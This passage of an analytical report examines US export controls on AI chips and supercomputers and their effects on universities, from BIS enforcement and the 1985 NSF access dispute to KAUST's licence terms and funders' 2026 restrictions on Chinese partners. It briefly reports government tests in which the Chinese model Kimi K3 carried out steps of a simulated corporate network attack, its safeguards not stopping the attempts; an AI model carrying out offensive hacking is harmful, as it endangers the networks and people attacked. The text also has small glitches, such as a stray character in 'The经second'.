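| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The bureau as a whole received $235 million for 2026 and asked for $450 million, according to Torres (2026), a trade lawyer. Kessler also said the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", which is far more than even the requested increase would allow.

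GAO reported in June 2025 that BIS's enforcement positions rose from 171 in 2013 to 247 in 2024. About 9% of positions across the bureau were vacant, and BIS hadn't made a long-term staffing plan since 2016. Without a current plan, it's hard to tell whether 669 is the right number.

In fiscal year 2025 BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. Only 54 took place before BIS decided on a licence, and the rest took place after shipment. Export control officers at embassies and consulates did about 88% of the checks. There were 12 of these officers in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), so each would have done about 135 checks that year, or more than two a week. An officer can confirm that a server is in its rack on the day of the visit but can't easily tell who used it the week before.

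Penalties have risen much faster than staff. BIS counted about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and indictments rose from 112 to 162. The Cadence case accounts for more than 40% of the 2025 total, so the 45% rise in indictments is a better measure of BIS's activity.

As BIS shifts towards punishment, universities may hear less from it and so find and report fewer of their own mistakes. When BIS settled with Indiana, the agency's enforcement director credited its work with universities for the result. But CSIS found in September 2026 that government training and outreach had slowed. BIS does still answer questions, and it handled 35,516 calls and emails from exporters in fiscal year 2025, about 15% more than the year before.

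### Three kinds of gap

**Some conduct falls outside the rules.** If Northwestern Polytechnical rented eight H200s in a Malaysian data centre, the rental would use about 1% of the computing power that triggers the remote access rule. The data centre could probably supply it legally, even though selling the university the same chips would be illegal. To close this gap, BIS would have to lower the threshold or add a separate rule for listed organisations, because more inspectors can't stop a legal rental. Congress may have to give BIS clearer power over remote access first.

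**Some violations can't be observed.** Reuters could name the company that sold the two H200s in Xi'an, but not the people who brought them into China. A campus has a similar problem, because its logs show how many GPUs a guest used but not whom the results were for. Some members of Congress want chips that report their location. This would help to find smuggled servers, but it wouldn't reveal that a guest in good standing was using chips in Ohio for someone else, because the chips wouldn't have moved.

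**Some known conduct is not pursued.** Northwestern Polytechnical posted its chip purchase on its own website. BIS could add the seller to the Entity List or, if it could get the serial numbers, use them to trace the chips. It can't send agents to arrest a dealer in Xi'an, and Chinese authorities have no reason to do so for BIS. This category is also the hardest for outsiders to confirm, because BIS rarely discusses open investigations. Almost two years passed between the first Reuters report on Super Micro servers and the charges against the company's co-founder.

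The subsidiary gap could be in enforcement or in the rules themselves. If BIS is right that its requirement never lapsed, the rules already covered these sales and BIS failed to pursue them. If exporters were right to think that BIS had suspended the requirement, the rules didn't effectively cover the sales until May 2026. The answer matters to any company deciding whether to report a sale from that year.

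### What does a lack of penalties prove?

The number of cases BIS brings against universities doesn't measure how well they comply. If BIS brings two cases in a year, it could have caught the only two universities that broke the rules, or 2% of the 100 that did.

Self-reporting makes the number even harder to interpret. Indiana and Princeton are on the public list partly because they looked for violations and reported them to BIS. A university that never audits its exports can have a cleaner record because it doesn't find its violations.

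There is some reason to think that violations really are rare on campus clusters, since most users never need a licence. That argument is much weaker for shared storage, where a university might never notice that it had exposed a controlled file.

Random audits would give a better estimate of the violation rate than penalties do. If auditors picked 3,000 guest accounts at random from many universities, checked which controlled files each account could open and found no violations, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.1%. They would need access to the files and to records of each guest's employer. Universities would be more willing to take part if BIS promised not to punish honest mistakes that the audit uncovered.

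## What happened when governments put conditions on university supercomputers?

In 1985 American universities refused a contract clause that would have kept Soviet-bloc and Chinese scholars off their new supercomputers. The agency paying for the machines proposed security measures and lists of users instead. Institutions abroad could not refuse conditions as easily, because they needed an export licence to get an American machine. India accepted a weaker Cray than its scientists had wanted, and KAUST, a research university in Saudi Arabia, accepted limits on who may use its supercomputer and for what. Since November 2026, universities in Malaysia and four other countries have needed licences for AI chips too. Staff can check fairly well who is using a machine and for how long, but limits on what it is used for have always depended mostly on trust.

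### The clause that universities refused

In early 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced $200 million for supercomputer centres at Cornell, Illinois, San Diego and the John von Neumann Center, which was run by a consortium of 12 universities that included Princeton. Other agencies were already drafting a national policy on foreign users. Physics Today's *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses* reports that NSF, without waiting for that policy, wrote contracts that barred citizens of China and the Warsaw Pact countries.

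The universities refused to sign. The new machines were for unclassified work, and academics could already use at least 17 supercomputers, all open to foreigners. At the time, an Eastern European scientist was studying comets on a Cray in Colorado, and private firms rented out Crays to anyone who could pay.

NSF backed down, though not in the same way everywhere. San Diego and the von Neumann Center agreed to follow whatever policy the government eventually adopted, and the von Neumann Center kept the right to withdraw. Cornell and Illinois objected even to that, and NSF dropped it for them. (In December the magazine reported that every contract contained the promise, so the final wording for those two is uncertain.)

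At the end of July, Sanger reported in *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* (1985) that the Pentagon wanted to go further and would try to keep Soviet-bloc students and scholars off virtually every supercomputer in the country. Its officials worried less about visitors stealing the technology than about them using it for nuclear weapons, aerodynamics and code-breaking. One of their examples, reported in Sanger's *Curb on Campus Computers* (1985), was a request by Soviet scientists to American colleagues for computer time to model the climate after a nuclear war. A Pentagon official thought the same work could help predict what a nuclear explosion would do to an American target.

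Academics replied that no Soviet scientist would reveal a secret military project by running it on an American computer, and that none would get enough computer time to finish one. The first point is fairly strong. The second is weaker, because government papers from that August record that scientists from the restricted countries had already received hundreds of hours on American supercomputers. Some officials thought that was enough for significant military work, although the papers don't identify any that was done.

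### The secret agreement with Japan

The government also had a reason it couldn't fully explain to the universities. The US State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985), a set of declassified papers, describes an agreement with Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. Both governments would make foreign sales conditional on denying access to nationals of countries proscribed by CoCom, the committee through which Western allies coordinated export controls against the communist states. West Germany also took part. Japan had refused about three dozen visa applications on this basis, but the United States had no matching rule at home.

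The State Department treated the agreement's existence as classified, although Physics Today had heard about some bilateral agreements by September. Officials considered three options for university and private machines:

- Bar nationals of the proscribed countries, using the visa system.
- Bar them but let the government grant exceptions case by case.
- Allow "indirect access", with each centre's managers screening and monitoring the work.

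A ban would affect few people, and the government could enforce it without making professors police it, but it would end joint work on harmless projects. Indirect access would preserve that work and let officials see more of what visitors were running. But it would leave the decisions to the centres' managers and make the foreign agreements hard to defend, because the United States could hardly forbid a buyer in Munich from doing what Cornell was doing.

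At a meeting on 12 August, officials chose the full ban as their opening position for talks with the universities. The Energy Department and the White House science office weren't yet persuaded that a ban was justified even on the government's own machines, and said the facts behind it were "not well developed".

Universities were a small part of the problem. Outside the Defense Department, the country had 65 American-made supercomputers, of which six were at universities, 29 at government sites and 30 at private organisations. Any paying customer could use two of the private machines. Officials conceded that the computing services offering this access knew their customers less well than universities knew their users, so a ban on campuses alone would have missed the users who were monitored least.

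### What NSF offered instead

Erich Bloch, NSF's director, sent the State Department a five-page alternative on 27 September. Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers* describes the measures, which the centres' directors had agreed to:

- Keep the computers in locked rooms, with staff on watch day and night.
- Give every user a password, and let users open other people's files only with the owner's permission.
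- Let anyone on site read the user manuals, but leave the maintenance manuals with the manufacturers.
- Allocate most computing time by peer review of research proposals.
- Record each user's time to the millisecond and report it to the project leader and NSF.
- Give NSF a list of all users, which intelligence agencies could also see.

Bloch thought that abuse by authorised users was a bigger danger than break-ins. He expected that a researcher who used more time than the results justified would soon attract attention, and that "loyal American scientists" would be especially alert if the researcher came from the Soviet bloc. His reasoning makes sense for a long calculation, but a short military job hidden among ordinary runs might not change the monthly total enough for anyone to ask about it.

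NSF also tried to find out how many people a ban would affect. John Connolly, who ran its supercomputing office, had the names of 700 project leaders checked and found two Czech citizens, or about 0.3%. This low count supports the argument that a ban would achieve little, but project leaders were the wrong group to count. Students and visiting scholars were more likely to come from the restricted countries, and they used the machines on someone else's grant.

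The American Physical Society opposed any government attempt to decide who could use unclassified university facilities, but it accepted that the government could classify information when national security required it.

### What the government adopted

President Reagan signed *National Security Decision Directive 189* in September 1985, in the middle of the dispute. He accepted that Eastern bloc intelligence services were targeting research at universities and federal laboratories, but the directive covered the results of fundamental research and didn't settle who could use a supercomputer.

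The following May, Schrage's *U.S. Seeking to Limit Access of Soviets to Computer Data* (1986) reported that the Pentagon had recently ruled against letting Soviet scientists use supercomputers in the United States. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official in charge of trade security, said the Pentagon presumed that access to a supercomputer was "the same as if you exported the supercomputer". It isn't clear that this ruling bound any university. NSF's general counsel had said that NSF would enforce a national policy signed by the President, but no published directive appears to have imposed such a policy on the four centres.

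In 2009, BIS concluded that supplying computing power isn't an export, the opposite of Bryen's view. The House's version of the Remote Access Security Act would move the law partway back towards his position.

Much of the government's power over the centres came from its funding. An NSF lawyer told Physics Today that if a university turned down the grant and bought its own supercomputer, Washington could do little except refuse or limit visas. Grant conditions have become stricter. Since 2025, NSF's allocation programme, ACCESS, has excluded users associated with certain foreign organisations. Unlike the 1985 clause, this rule does not depend on citizenship, so a Chinese student employed by an American university can still get computing time.

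### A Cray for India

A foreign buyer who rejected the conditions didn't get the computer. In the mid-1980s the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore wanted a two-processor Cray X-MP/24. American officials feared that India would use it for nuclear weapons or missiles, or that Soviet visitors would gain access. In 1987, after long negotiations, the US government offered a single-processor X-MP/14 for monsoon forecasting at a government weather centre in New Delhi. Cray delivered it in 1988, with safeguards meant to restrict it to forecasting.

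The choice of buyer probably made the safeguards easier to enforce. A weather centre runs much the same programs every day, so a weapons calculation would stand out more than at a research institute, where users are always running new programs.

By 1996 the EAR listed standard safeguards that the government could attach to a supercomputer licence. The buyer might have to station security staff at the computer around the clock. These staff would approve users, create accounts and assign passwords. They would also read the usage logs daily and keep them for at least a year. They could inspect a program before it ran, or stop it and examine the output. The manufacturer would keep representatives on site or within easy reach to guide them.

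These conditions went well beyond Bloch's offer, because a guard could examine the work as well as time it. But the guard usually worked for the buyer. If the Indian government had wanted to run a weapons program, its security staff would have found it hard to refuse. The manufacturer's representatives were a better check, since Cray risked losing future licences, but they would have had to recognise that the program was for weapons.

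### How ordinary computers overtook the thresholds

In 1985 a supercomputer meant a machine that could do more than 100 million calculations a second. A single H100 does 67 trillion at 64-bit precision, or 670,000 times as many. Any fixed threshold was going to cover ordinary computers eventually, and the 1985 one did within a few years.

India responded to the American restrictions by setting up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in 1988. By 1991 the centre had built the PARAM 8000 by linking commercially available processors. Each processor was far slower than a Cray, but linking them let India build a supercomputer instead of buying one. The Indian Institute of Science got a Cray in 2015 that was millions of times faster than the one it had first requested.

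The American thresholds also rose quickly. For countries such as China and India, the 1996 rules set limits of 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. By 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop computer exceeded the lower limit, and Apple advertised this. In 2002 the government raised the limit to 190,000.

Raising the threshold also removed the safeguards, because the government attached them to licences. An exporter that no longer needed a licence to sell a computer to a Chinese institute didn't have to arrange guards or daily log checks there. By April 1997, 46 American supercomputers were in China, according to a senior Commerce Department official, and at least one belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. That November, Congress ordered officials to visit computers above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery to countries like China,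 and officials ended up making more and more visits to increasingly ordinary machines.

The same thing has started to happen with AI chips. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card made for computer games, has a TPP of about 5,285, above the 4,800 limit in 3A090.a.

### KAUST and its American licence

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), near Jeddah, bought its Shaheen III supercomputer from the American company HPE. The machine's ordinary processors were running in 2023, but its AI chips had not arrived. That autumn, staff worried that the university's Chinese partnerships would prevent their delivery. LCRS Politica's *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips*, a reposted news report, quotes one person as saying that many of those involved had raised the risk with KAUST's leaders. The United States hadn't yet blocked such exports to the Middle East,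 but in October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement to Saudi Arabia.

This is evidence of what staff feared, but it doesn't show that BIS demanded the exclusion of Chinese users. KAUST's published rules for the older part of the machine suggest a less drastic arrangement.

KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (2024) covers Shaheen III's ordinary processors and Ibex, a smaller cluster that includes GPUs. The university lets its authorised students and staff use both systems. It also admits outside organisations and nationals from two groups of countries, Tier 1 and Tier 3, if American rules and the licence allow it. Tier 3 includes China, India, Israel and Saudi Arabia, where KAUST is based. Iran, Cuba, North Korea and Syria are in neither tier.

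The tiers come from an EAR exception for computer exports and descend from the rules of the 1990s. They weren't written to decide who may use a university's machine, and neither includes the United States or Canada. Read literally, KAUST's country rule therefore admits a Chinese university but not a Canadian one. KAUST is very unlikely to have intended this. It can also admit organisations that the US government has approved in the licence.

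An outside group that wants to use Shaheen III goes through several checks:

1. Its organisation signs an application and names an authorised representative.
2. Every user applies separately.
3. KAUST compares the users and the organisation with the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Entity List with several others.
4. The project leader submits a detailed proposal for a committee to assess.
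5. Once the project starts, the leader reports at least every three months on everything the group has done on the machine.

KAUST disables Shaheen III accounts after 60 days without use, compared with 365 days at Purdue or Florida. It bans military, national security and intelligence work, as well as work on weapons, rockets and certain drones. Shaheen III users must also work in one of a long list of fields, from desalination to computational biology. The list includes "data science and engineering" and "industrial and economic development", so it excludes very little civilian research. Ibex users may do any research that the university's policies and export rules permit.

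HPE transferred ownership of the AI chips to KAUST in October 2025. According to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025), the transfer complied with BIS's licence conditions, and researchers would start using the chips in early 2026. The conditions for these chips don't appear to be public, but they may be stricter than the 2024 rules, which KAUST said it would revise as licence conditions changed.

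KAUST therefore got its machine about two years after staff raised the alarm. Under the remote access rule, it would now need a further licence if it supplied 759 of its 2,800 AI chips, about 27%, to organisations headquartered in China or other covered countries.

### Chips licensed to a company in the Emirates

The best-known licence in the United Arab Emirates went to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The National reported the approval in *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). G42 is helping to build Stargate UAE, a planned group of AI data centres that will draw a gigawatt of power.

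An Emirati university that rents these chips from G42 instead of importing its own doesn't apply for the export licence. This saves a great deal of paperwork, but the university can't negotiate the conditions. It has to satisfy G42, which is responsible for satisfying BIS. If G42 decided that accounts for Chinese co-authors were too risky, the university might have to go without them even if BIS hadn't asked for that. KAUST owns its machine, so it can at least write its own procedures within the licence.

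Researchers abroad can also use chips that stay in the United States. In 2023 Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence helped develop Jais, an Arabic language model, on a supercomputer in California.

### Five more countries that need licences

The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Morrison Foerster points out that it also covers transfers within those countries. Universities there now face the sort of licence application that KAUST's supplier had to make, even if all their users are local.

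BIS exempts chips going to companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, if the exporter reports the transaction. The National University of Singapore doesn't qualify, but an American cloud company's data centre in Singapore does. The easiest way for a Singaporean professor to get 64 H100s may now be to rent them from that company. The rule could therefore move university research onto American clouds, whose operators would decide which users to accept.

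The summary of the rule mentions no exemption for universities or small orders, so even a single H100 for a teaching laboratory in Bangkok now appears to need a licence application. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let most recipients import chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS never enforced that rule, so universities haven't lost an allowance they were using.

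The deadlines affect universities that have already placed orders. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), Johnson reports that companies with pending sales have 90 days to get the new licences. The rule gives those 90 days to data centres that already supply large amounts of computing power to covered companies. Morrison Foerster describes a separate 30-day allowance for shipments, but only for qualifying goods already on their way. A university in São Paulo whose servers were still in the factory on 19 November should assume that its supplier needs a licence.

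BIS may add more countries. It has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter export rules on countries whose governments tolerate evasion, so a careless university could create a problem for its whole country.

### A Malaysian university gives a Chinese laboratory accounts

Suppose a public university in Penang bought 16 H100s in 2024 and now wants 64 more. It is studying rice diseases with a laboratory at an unlisted university in Guangzhou and wants to give accounts to the laboratory.

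The university can probably open accounts on the 16 older chips without a licence. The chips stay in Penang under its control, and BIS doesn't treat computing power as an export. Even if the laboratory used all 16 at once, it would reach about 2% of the threshold in the remote access rule. The new requirement applies when chips move or change hands, so the university doesn't need a licence to keep running a machine it already owns.

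The 64 new chips need a licence whoever uses them, because they are going to Malaysia. The supplier would normally apply, naming the university as the end user, and BIS could ask about foreign collaborators before deciding. The university should tell the supplier about Guangzhou at this point, because misleading BIS in an application is itself a violation.

BIS could approve the sale on condition that no organisation headquartered in China uses the machine. Giving such an organisation one account with access to a single H100 would breach the licence, even though that chip has only 0.13% of the computing power that triggers the remote access rule. If BIS instead copied KAUST's published terms, the Guangzhou researchers could have accounts after screening, and the professor in Penang would report on their work every three months. The remote access threshold would hardly matter in either case,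 because all 80 chips together have a TPP of about 1.27 million, roughly a tenth of the threshold.

The arrangement would become riskier if the university reserved a whole server for the laboratory and gave the laboratory administrator control. BIS could argue that the laboratory had become the end user, which would make the change an in-country transfer to an organisation headquartered in China. That argument is much harder to make when the laboratory has ordinary accounts and the university's own staff run the scheduler.

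If BIS refused the licence, the university could rent chips from an American company's data centre in Malaysia, but it would still have to ask whether the company accepted users from Guangzhou.

### What British universities check

Britain doesn't need a licence for ordinary chip purchases, so a British university usually has no licence conditions to follow, but its American equipment can still be subject to the EAR. HEECA's *Using US-Derived Research Equipment in the UK* (2022), guidance from an association of export control staff at British universities, explains when that matters.

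HEECA applies BIS's six-part test of "use" and, like Minnesota, concludes that merely operating equipment is rarely controlled. It warns that some military and space items are exceptions, because their entries can control one of the six activities on its own.

For ordinary equipment, the university should check whether it needs a licence if the user is a North Korean national without protected status or appears on a US government list. It should also check if the work is for military intelligence or involves missiles or chemical or biological weapons. Iranian, Cuban and Syrian nationals don't need a licence merely to receive EAR99 technology in Britain.

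HEECA's advice on listed users is stricter than BIS's advisory opinions. HEECA tells universities that a listed user needs a licence to use the equipment at all, whereas BIS regards computing power as a service outside the EAR. HEECA was writing about laboratory equipment in general, which a visitor may handle, so its advice shouldn't be read as a ruling on remote accounts. The advice is still a sensible default for a guest from a listed university, who will probably receive files as well as computing time.

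The guidance gives another example of an outdated threshold. One of the EAR's military controls covers microprocessors that reach 5 billion calculations a second, and HEECA assumes that this includes all modern microprocessors.

HEECA last updated the guidance in June 2022, four months before the first AI chip controls. A university that follows it will screen a guest's name but might not ask where the guest's employer has its headquarters, or how many chips all such guests can use in total. Bristol would need to know both to apply the remote access rule to Isambard-AI.

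### Which conditions can anyone check?

NSF's centres, licensed buyers in the 1990s and KAUST all controlled passwords and kept records. They differed more in how they checked the purpose of the work.

| | NSF centres, 1985 proposal | Standard safeguards, 1990s | KAUST's Shaheen III, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a job runs | Peer review of most proposals | Security staff approve users and may inspect programs | Screening and a detailed proposal |
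| While it runs | Staff record computing time | Security staff may stop it | No routine inspection of programs in the published rules |
| Afterwards | Project leaders and NSF see the time used | Security staff read the logs and may examine output | The project leader reports every three months |
| Who mainly does the checking | Scientists and centre staff | The buyer's security staff, with help from the manufacturer | University staff and a committee |

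An outside inspector could easily check some of these conditions. The inspector could compare KAUST's list of users with the Consolidated Screening List, confirm that accounts stop working after 60 idle days and count the quarterly reports, but these checks would not show whether the reports were true.

Combustion research shows how hard it is to check what a supercomputer is being used for. KAUST allows work on clean combustion and bans work on missiles. A researcher can use the same fluid dynamics program to simulate a gas turbine or a rocket engine, changing only the engine's shape, the fuel and the operating conditions. The scheduler would record the same program name and a similar number of hours for both. A guard in the 1990s who read the source code might also have missed the difference.

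A combustion engineer who looked at the input files would probably notice a forbidden job. KAUST or BIS could have an engineer from outside the project pick a few jobs at random each quarter and compare their inputs with the proposal. The researchers would have to let an outsider see unpublished work, and the check would miss most jobs. But if someone ran 60 forbidden jobs, an engineer who sampled 5% of all jobs would have about a 95% chance of opening at least one of them.

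## What have the controls done to open research?

The chip controls have not made American universities retreat from AI research, an outcome a prominent critic feared from broader rules. Scientists in the United States who worked with Chinese colleagues have lost funding since 2019, and more of them have stopped publishing, but both trends began three years before the first chip controls. The clearest recent changes come from research funders. In 2026 the Pentagon and the National Science Foundation pushed universities away from Chinese partners on government lists.

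### Villasenor's prediction

In the Brookings essay *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024), John Villasenor argued that the chip controls can be evaded because a Chinese company can rent chips that it can't buy. He warned that Congress might respond by controlling cloud access or AI systems themselves. If Congress defined the controlled technology broadly, the deemed export rule would apply to foreign students on American campuses.

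The essay puts foreign nationals at 74% of full-time graduate students in electrical engineering and 72% in computer and information sciences. Most universities couldn't run separate laboratories for citizens, so Villasenor expected them to "dramatically scale back their AI research".

Two bills prompted the warning. One would have barred Americans from supporting the remote use of 3A090 and 4A090 chips by organisations in China or Macau. The other, the ENFORCE Act, would have let the government require licences to export AI systems that posed a serious security risk or could foreseeably be modified to pose one. Villasenor thought this might cover most advanced AI. Image recognition, for example, can describe a painting to a blind visitor or pick out a military target. A House committee approved the ENFORCE Act by 43 votes to 3 in May 2024, but neither bill became law.

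The first step of the argument has held up well. Chinese companies turned to rented chips, reportedly on a huge scale, and BIS responded with a rule in November 2026. But the rule targets overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power, and the AI chip licence requirements still exclude deemed exports. So the argument's claim that a control on technology would reach the student in Ohio does not hold for now.

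The percentages are also weaker evidence than they look. They come from a 2021 report, so they describe enrolment before the chip controls and can't show how many foreign students the field has today. They cover all full-time graduate students, including master's students who mainly take courses. They also include every foreign nationality, which is appropriate for assessing a rule that covers all foreign persons, but a rule aimed at China would not affect most Indian or German students.

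The government's June 2026 order to Anthropic was such a rule, and it led the company to switch off two models for everyone. This supports Villasenor's point that dividing users by citizenship is hard.

The order is only a loose match for what a university would face, though, because a university has visa records and would probably have months to prepare. The order also lasted only 18 days, too short to show up in anyone's publication record.

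*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) advises countries without their own leading AI developers to keep open-weight models as a fallback, because a government can withdraw access so quickly. Researchers who switched would lose some capability. In July 2026, British and American government testers tested the Chinese open model Kimi K3 on carrying out a simulated attack on a corporate network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, which the testers ran without their usual safeguards.

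### What happened to scientists with Chinese co-authors?

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares how funding and publications changed after 2019 for two groups of US-based scientists and engineers. The first group contains 6,926 people who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors between 2009 and 2013. They were matched with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. The经second group provides an estimate of what would have happened to the first without the tension between the US and Chinese governments.

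Scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal research money a year than expected based on the comparison group. Their funding from all sources fell by 10.8%, a result just short of conventional statistical significance. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the comparison group. Before 2019, the two groups had stopped publishing at the same rate.

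Scientists of Asian descent made up 56% of the China-linked group but 64% of those in it who stopped publishing. (The researchers inferred ethnicity from names with a computer model, so some of these labels will be wrong.)

Many scientists changed research topics. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing the journals cited in each new paper with those the scientist had cited before. They mention Gang Chen of MIT, who moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Among scientists who changed topics, the China-linked group had no significant gap in federal funding, while China-linked scientists who kept their old topics lost more funding than their counterparts.

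Changing topics didn't clearly protect scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers. In the fields with the most departures, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, scientists who changed topics lost even more. New topics also tended to bring fewer citations.

The study measures the whole deterioration in relations between the two countries, including but not limited to export controls. General budget cuts are less of a problem for the comparison, because both groups faced them. Visa limits and the pandemic are harder to rule out. China kept its borders closed longer than most countries, which would have hurt people with Chinese collaborators more than those with German ones.

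Another possible cause is the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) links it to the targeting of hundreds of US scientists of Chinese descent and to a "chilling effect" on others. The forum campaigns for those scientists, but the research that Li and colleagues cite also describes fear, uncertainty and withdrawal.

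Fear could explain part of the fall in funding. The data count grants won, so they don't distinguish professors who stopped applying from those who were turned down. Li and colleagues cite survey evidence that senior scientists became less likely to apply for federal money. A university can't fix this reluctance by telling people their cluster accounts are legal.

### Are Americans and Chinese writing fewer papers together?

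US and Chinese researchers are publishing fewer papers together, although the counts don't explain why. *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, a 2023 analysis of several countries' publications, found a decline in joint papers and considered geopolitics a reasonable explanation. According to *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022), the US share of the world's internationally co-authored papers dropped from 40% to 35% in 2021. The proportion of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell from about 25% to 23%. Neither analysis separates the effect of export controls from the effects of visas, funding or the pandemic, which is especially difficult to do for 2021.

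The Seven Sons of National Defence, a group of Chinese universities, published less with American institutions after the United States imposed restrictions, and more with partners in China and other countries. This is what one would expect from putting them on the Entity List, but in 2020 the United States also began refusing visas to many graduate students with ties to such universities, which would probably have reduced joint work even without the listing.

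### How did AI research in China respond?

The most relevant work on the chip controls themselves is about China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) comb ​ines policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, patents and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It finds that after October 2022, Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on doing AI with less computing power, including by compressing models, running them more efficiently and fine-tuning only a small part of their weights.

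Jin and colleagues also counted forks, the copies programmers make of a shared project so they can change it. Around major US policy events, a typical language-model project associated with China gained an extra 0.143 forks a week, or about one every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 a week for a typical American project. The difference was largest around the chip controls.

These are associations, and the timing makes them hard to interpret. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first chip controls and set off a worldwide rush into language models. Chinese policy had also encouraged open-source AI before the controls. The study isn't specific to universities, and it doesn't separate the effects of the controls from those of visa limits or the pandemic.

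If the controls did push Chinese developers towards openness, American researchers have benefited. They use Chinese open models in their papers at roughly the same rate as Chinese researchers. The University of Florida has banned Chinese models on its cluster, but it did so under a university policy, since export law doesn't prevent a student from downloading a published model.

### What have funders and universities changed?

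The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, keeps a list of foreign institutions under section 1286 of the 2019 defence law. It says the list is meant to counter unwanted foreign influence on research it funds. The list originally focused on institutions tied to the military. The Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong in July 2026, according to *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026). CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, counts 130 institutions on the list, 88 of them Chinese.

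In August the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to review their academic, financial and research ties with foreign partners. The partners were mostly Chinese universities and military training institutions, according to *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships* (Hollingsworth, 2026). Universities that didn't comply risked losing federal funding, according to *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026).

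Physics World names Harvard, MIT, Cornell and Johns Hopkins among the 30 and notes that the Pentagon gave no reason for its selection. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign also received a letter and replied publicly, promising a coordinated review and defending transparent international collaboration.

By 19 October universities had ended more than 80 collaborations, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). That averages fewer than three per university. The total is good evidence that universities changed their conduct, but it doesn't separate weapons-related projects from studies of rice diseases. It also measures the effect of threatening universities' grants rather than the effect of export controls, since placement on the Pentagon's list doesn't by itself create an export licence requirement.

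NSF went further in a letter of 8 July, announcing that it would stop the researchers it funds from collaborating with organisations on government restricted lists. *US-funded researchers barred from working with blacklisted Chinese entities from 2027* (Hsiao, 2026) gives the planned start as fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. NSF had previously considered such work case by case. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the ban also covers the listed organisations' employees.

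Suppose the Ohio student's co-author works at Fudan, the project has NSF money, and NSF applies the Pentagon's list. The co-author could still read the published paper and download the model, and export law might still allow the guest account. But the two could no longer do the work together under the grant.

The White House budget office proposed broader limits on 29 May. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, warns that the proposal could end federal funding for major scientific collaborations. According to the law firm Dorsey, it would extend NASA's restriction on working with China to all federal awards and would cover travel and a project's share of overhead. This could affect conference trips, and it might also affect computing clusters, since overhead helps pay for computing on many campuses. The office aimed to have a final rule in force by 1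 October 2026, according to Brownstein's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance Proposed Rule Summary* (2026).

Less visible changes are much harder to count, because a research group that decides not to post its code, or not to interview a Chinese applicant, rarely records that export controls were the reason.

### The security case

A joint project can transfer more than its published papers do. A co-author also learns which experiments failed and how to run the equipment, and may get unpublished data or computing time. Limits on co-authorship can therefore serve a purpose even though the Chinese military can read the published papers.

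John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a hearing on research linked to the Energy Department about dozens of cases involving Chinese supercomputers connected to the country's nuclear weapons programme (*Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*). If he is right, American scientists were working alongside institutions that the controls are meant to slow down. The number of cases does not show what the weapons designers gained from this contact. Tighter rules on American campus clusters would not have helped, because the supercomputers were in China.

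The line between civilian and military universities is also unclear. Kharon reports that Fudan held a signing ceremony for strategic cooperation with Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics in July 2025, and that the United States put the company on the Entity List two months later. Timothy Heath, a former China analyst for the US military, told Kharon that the Pentagon's new listings reflect how deeply China's civilian universities cooperate with its armed forces. These ties are a much stronger reason to scrutinise a project with Fudan's chip researchers than one with its medical school.

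Open research can help a military institution without any collaboration. Northwestern Polytechnical rented chips to fine-tune AI models, and a published model is the obvious starting point for fine-tuning. The government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. But a Chinese company made Kimi K3, so restricting American universities wouldn't have limited access to it.

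The universities accept that some partnerships are too risky. In the letter that Zhang describes, the AAU and APLU defended the Pentagon's practice of assessing each project separately, because it allows work in fields where China is ahead. Cutting ties in those fields could deprive the United States of more knowledge than it protects. The two associations also pointed out that agencies were losing many of the staff who run research security policy.

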